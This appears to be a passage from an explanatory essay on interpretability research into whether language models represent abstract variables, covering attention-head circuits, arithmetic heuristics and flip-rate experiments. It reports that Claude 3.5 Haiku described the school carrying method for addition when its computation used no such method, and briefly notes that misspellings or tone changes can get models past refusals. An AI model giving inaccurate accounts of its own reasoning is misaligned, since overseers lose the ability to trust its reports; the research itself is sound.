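The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the examples had followed ABB, the answer would have been "ixe". In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random, so a model can't rely on knowing which ones usually go together. Llama-3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly.

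Researchers already knew of a simpler mechanism for continuing patterns, called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came next. That doesn't help here, because "ks" and "ixe" occur only in the last line. Yang and colleagues propose that the model uses three kinds of attention head instead:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last token of each example with the ones before it. In "iac ilege iac", they find a match with the first token. What they bring back is mainly the position of the match and not the token "iac", so their output amounts to the variable A.
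- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the variables from the ends of the examples and predict that A comes next here too.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, use A as a pointer. They find the token that fills A in the unfinished line and fetch "ks".

To fetch the token, the model must have bound A to "ks". A transformer can do this more easily than with a tensor product, because it keeps a separate vector at each token position and doesn't have to pack the whole line into one. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2024 that language models bind two things by adding the same identifying vector to both. In "the cat is black and the dog is brown", one vector would mark "cat" and "black", and another would mark "dog" and "brown". Yang and colleagues assume that models mark tokens with their variables in a similar way.

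### Changing the variable and keeping the token

To locate these heads, the researchers needed to change a variable without changing any token that went with it. They built pairs of prompts in which the same token ends each example but fills a different role:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

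They then ran the ABA prompt but replaced the output of one head at the end of each example with its output from the ABB prompt. If the head's output represents tokens, this should have no effect, since both prompts have the same tokens at those positions. If it represents variables, the model should move towards treating the ABA prompt as ABB and answering "ixe". Neither prompt has "ixe" as its answer, so the replacement can't have carried that answer over from the ABB prompt.

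The same replacement at the end of the whole prompt identified the symbolic induction heads. For the retrieval heads, both prompts followed ABA, but one swapped "ks" and "ixe", so the variable was the same and only the token to fetch differed.

Each kind of replacement had a clear effect in a small number of heads. The three groups of heads appeared in the expected order of layers, and their attention went where the researchers had hypothesized. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result with other heads.

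The score measures how far a replacement shifts the model's preference from one answer to the other. If "ks" leads "ixe" by 4 points before the replacement and by 1 point after it, the head scores 3, even though the model still answers "ks". The scores therefore show which heads contribute, but not how often moving the variable changes the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. With ten examples, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect, and all of them had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

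The researchers found the same three stages in Llama when it solved analogies with letters ("i j k" becomes "i j l") and with words ("rich" is to "poor" as "energetic" is to "idle"). But the tasks didn't all use the same heads. For the word analogies, a symbolic induction head that mattered for antonyms tended not to matter for synonyms, with a correlation of −0.63. So the model seems to have several mechanisms that follow these stages, rather than one general mechanism for every relation.

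### How much of the token remains

If A were a perfect symbol, the output of a symbol abstraction head would be the same for "iac" as for "ptest". Yang and colleagues compared the outputs across many prompts and asked whether they resembled one another more when they shared a variable or when they shared a token. These are the correlations with each pattern:

| Heads | Same variable | Same token |
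|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads thus mainly reflect the variable, but they still carry some information about the token. Much less of that information remains at the next stage, and the retrieval heads then recover the token, as expected.

A vector can contain information about the token while a separate part of it represents the variable in the same way every time. To check this, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell A from B on one set of tokens and tested it on a completely different set. Its accuracy was 98.6% for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. The variables were somewhat less distinct when the model gave a wrong answer.

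This is good evidence that the model represents A and B independently of the token, but a probe can't show that later layers use only that part of the vector. The replacements don't show this either, because each one moved a vector between prompts with the same tokens. The results could have been the same if the model had a separate representation for every token, such as "A, filled by iac".

Earlier researchers had averaged each attention head's output over many prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one token. They then inserted the average into a prompt with scrambled answers, and for some heads this made the right answer more likely. In Llama, those heads were nearly the same as the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86, though each one raised the probability only slightly.

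In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate form of the three stages. In the later version, they leave this question open.

### Adding 36 and 59

Evidence from inside language models suggests that they don't do arithmetic with symbolic rules that work for any digits, like the method taught in schools. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced simple arithmetic in several models of the time to a small set of neurons, each of which responded to some numerical pattern. One might respond when a number falls within a certain range, another when the result leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, if one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180 and another raises the score of every answer that ends in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 all get support from both, and other neurons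 have to narrow the choice. The paper calls this a bag of heuristics. No single neuron does the subtraction, but together these neurons explained most of the models' accuracy.

In the same study as the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues found a more orderly process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, applying the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

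When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is mathematically correct, but their analysis found no sign of it in the model's computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately.

The two paths are partly general, though. The last-digit path treats 36, 136 and 9,876 alike, so "ends in 6" is a role that many numbers can fill. Lindsey and colleagues also found this path active outside explicit sums, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The school method also relies on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15. But it uses the same table for every column and passes the carry along, so it works for numbers of any length. Claude's method needs an estimate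 accurate to within about 5, or the model will choose the wrong ten.

A model can therefore use variables for one task and a collection of special cases for another, or combine them in one problem. The Claude model that went from 21 to 42 to 49 found its intermediate results in order, but may have used heuristics to reach each one.

### Whether approximate symbols are symbols

Yang and colleagues think their results count against both sides of an old dispute. Models that use abstract variables are not just repeating statistical patterns in their training text. The variables also emerged without being built in, which contradicts the claim that a network needs innate symbolic machinery. But if networks reason abstractly only after developing their own symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that such reasoning requires symbols.

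McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument about how networks represent their input. They approximate a network's vectors with a single equation:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here the fᵢ are fillers and the rᵢ are their roles, as in the example with cats and dogs, while W and b stretch and shift the result into the network's format. The researchers fit the equation to the network's vectors, then replaced those vectors with E. The network's behaviour stayed largely the same. This held for small networks of three designs and for seven language models. The most extensive tests were on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and covered arithmetic, logic, code and language.

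The equation also predicts the effects of edits. When the researchers took a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the researchers had fitted it without any such sentences. That would be hard to explain if the network stored a separate vector for every pairing, such as "scientist as subject", although such vectors could in principle account for the effects of the edits.

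These results concern how a network encodes its input more than how it uses that encoding. A network could represent 36 as a 3 in the tens place and a 6 in the units place, then add it to 59 with a collection of heuristics. The encoding would meet the first two conditions for a symbol, but the method of addition would not meet the last.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) draw a different conclusion from similar evidence, although those colleagues include McCoy and one of Yang's co-authors, Taylor Webb. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. In their view, symbols describe the problem well. Grammar, logic and arithmetic are symbolic systems, and both people and models learn from what such systems produce. But the procedure may only approximate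 those systems. If networks can combine ideas and learn rules about as well as people do, those abilities no longer prove that the human mind computes with symbols.

They also point out that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, which a symbolic procedure wouldn't easily explain. They expect networks to fall between implementing symbols and doing without them, and say that researchers still need a theory of when one kind of system implements another.

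The classical view holds that symbolic operations depend only on structure, which leaves less room for this middle ground. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that the mind has rules over variables that apply to every instance, familiar or not. A critic who holds this view can accept all of Yang and colleagues' measurements and still deny that they found symbols, because something that carries traces of "iac", and might work less well with another token, would not be a true variable.

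One reply is that people would fail the same test. They often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The critic can answer that people have the rule but sometimes let their beliefs override it, or that this kind of human reasoning isn't symbolic either.

A better reply is that a variable can carry traces of the token and still be a symbol, as long as those traces don't change what later layers do with it. The voltages that represent a 1 in a computer chip vary slightly, but we still say the chip uses symbols because its circuits treat every voltage above a threshold alike.

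### Moving a variable between tokens

An experiment can test this directly. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns and estimated each variable by averaging vectors over 1,000 prompts. They then took prompts with new tokens and changed the vector z at the end of the example:

z′ = z − e_A + e_B

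Here e_A and e_B are the averages for the two variables. Subtracting e_A and adding e_B replaces variable A with B and keeps anything specific to the token. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. Unlike Yang and colleagues' test, this one counts changed answers and moves the variable between tokens.

| Training data | Flip rate |
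|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |

The networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new ones. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems with at least 95% accuracy, but moving the variable hardly ever changed their answers. Accuracy alone would have suggested that they had learned the rule as well as the others. With much longer training, their flip rate rose sharply, so a network can begin with a shortcut and develop variables later.

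Li and Webb also deliberately created a shortcut by making some training sets in which each token only ever filled A or only ever filled B. A network could then recognise ABA because the example ended in an "A token", without comparing that token with the others. Networks trained this way still did nearly perfectly on ordinary tests, but their flip rate was close to zero. When the tokens swapped roles, the networks trained on 100 tokens failed. The swap test is useful because a low flip rate could also mean that the averages had missed how a network stores its variables.

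The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, although they had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, in which Yang and colleagues found no robust ones. The design can therefore support these heads, and GPT-2 probably lacked the right training. Instead of developing the other two kinds of head, the small transformers rotated the vectors at the last position so that the right token was where the output layer would read it. A network can thus apply a rule over variables without the particular circuit found in Llama. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%. As with Lake and Baroni's grammars, varied practice mattered more than the architecture.

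Researchers could decide between the classical critic and those who accept approximate symbols by measuring the flip rate in a large language model separately for different kinds of token, such as common words, fragments, digits and words with strong associations. If the variables are symbols in the strict sense, an average taken from one kind of token should work equally well on all the others, and exchanging only the token-specific remainder should never change which variable the model selects. If the flip rate varies with the token, the variables are approximate, and the size of the variation would show how approximate they are.

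The same test would work for arithmetic. If a model uses the school method, the carry in 27 + 18 is the same as the carry in 36 + 59, and inserting either one into 32 + 54 should change the answer from 86 to 96. A model that adds by estimating the size of the sum and looking up the last digit has no carry to insert.
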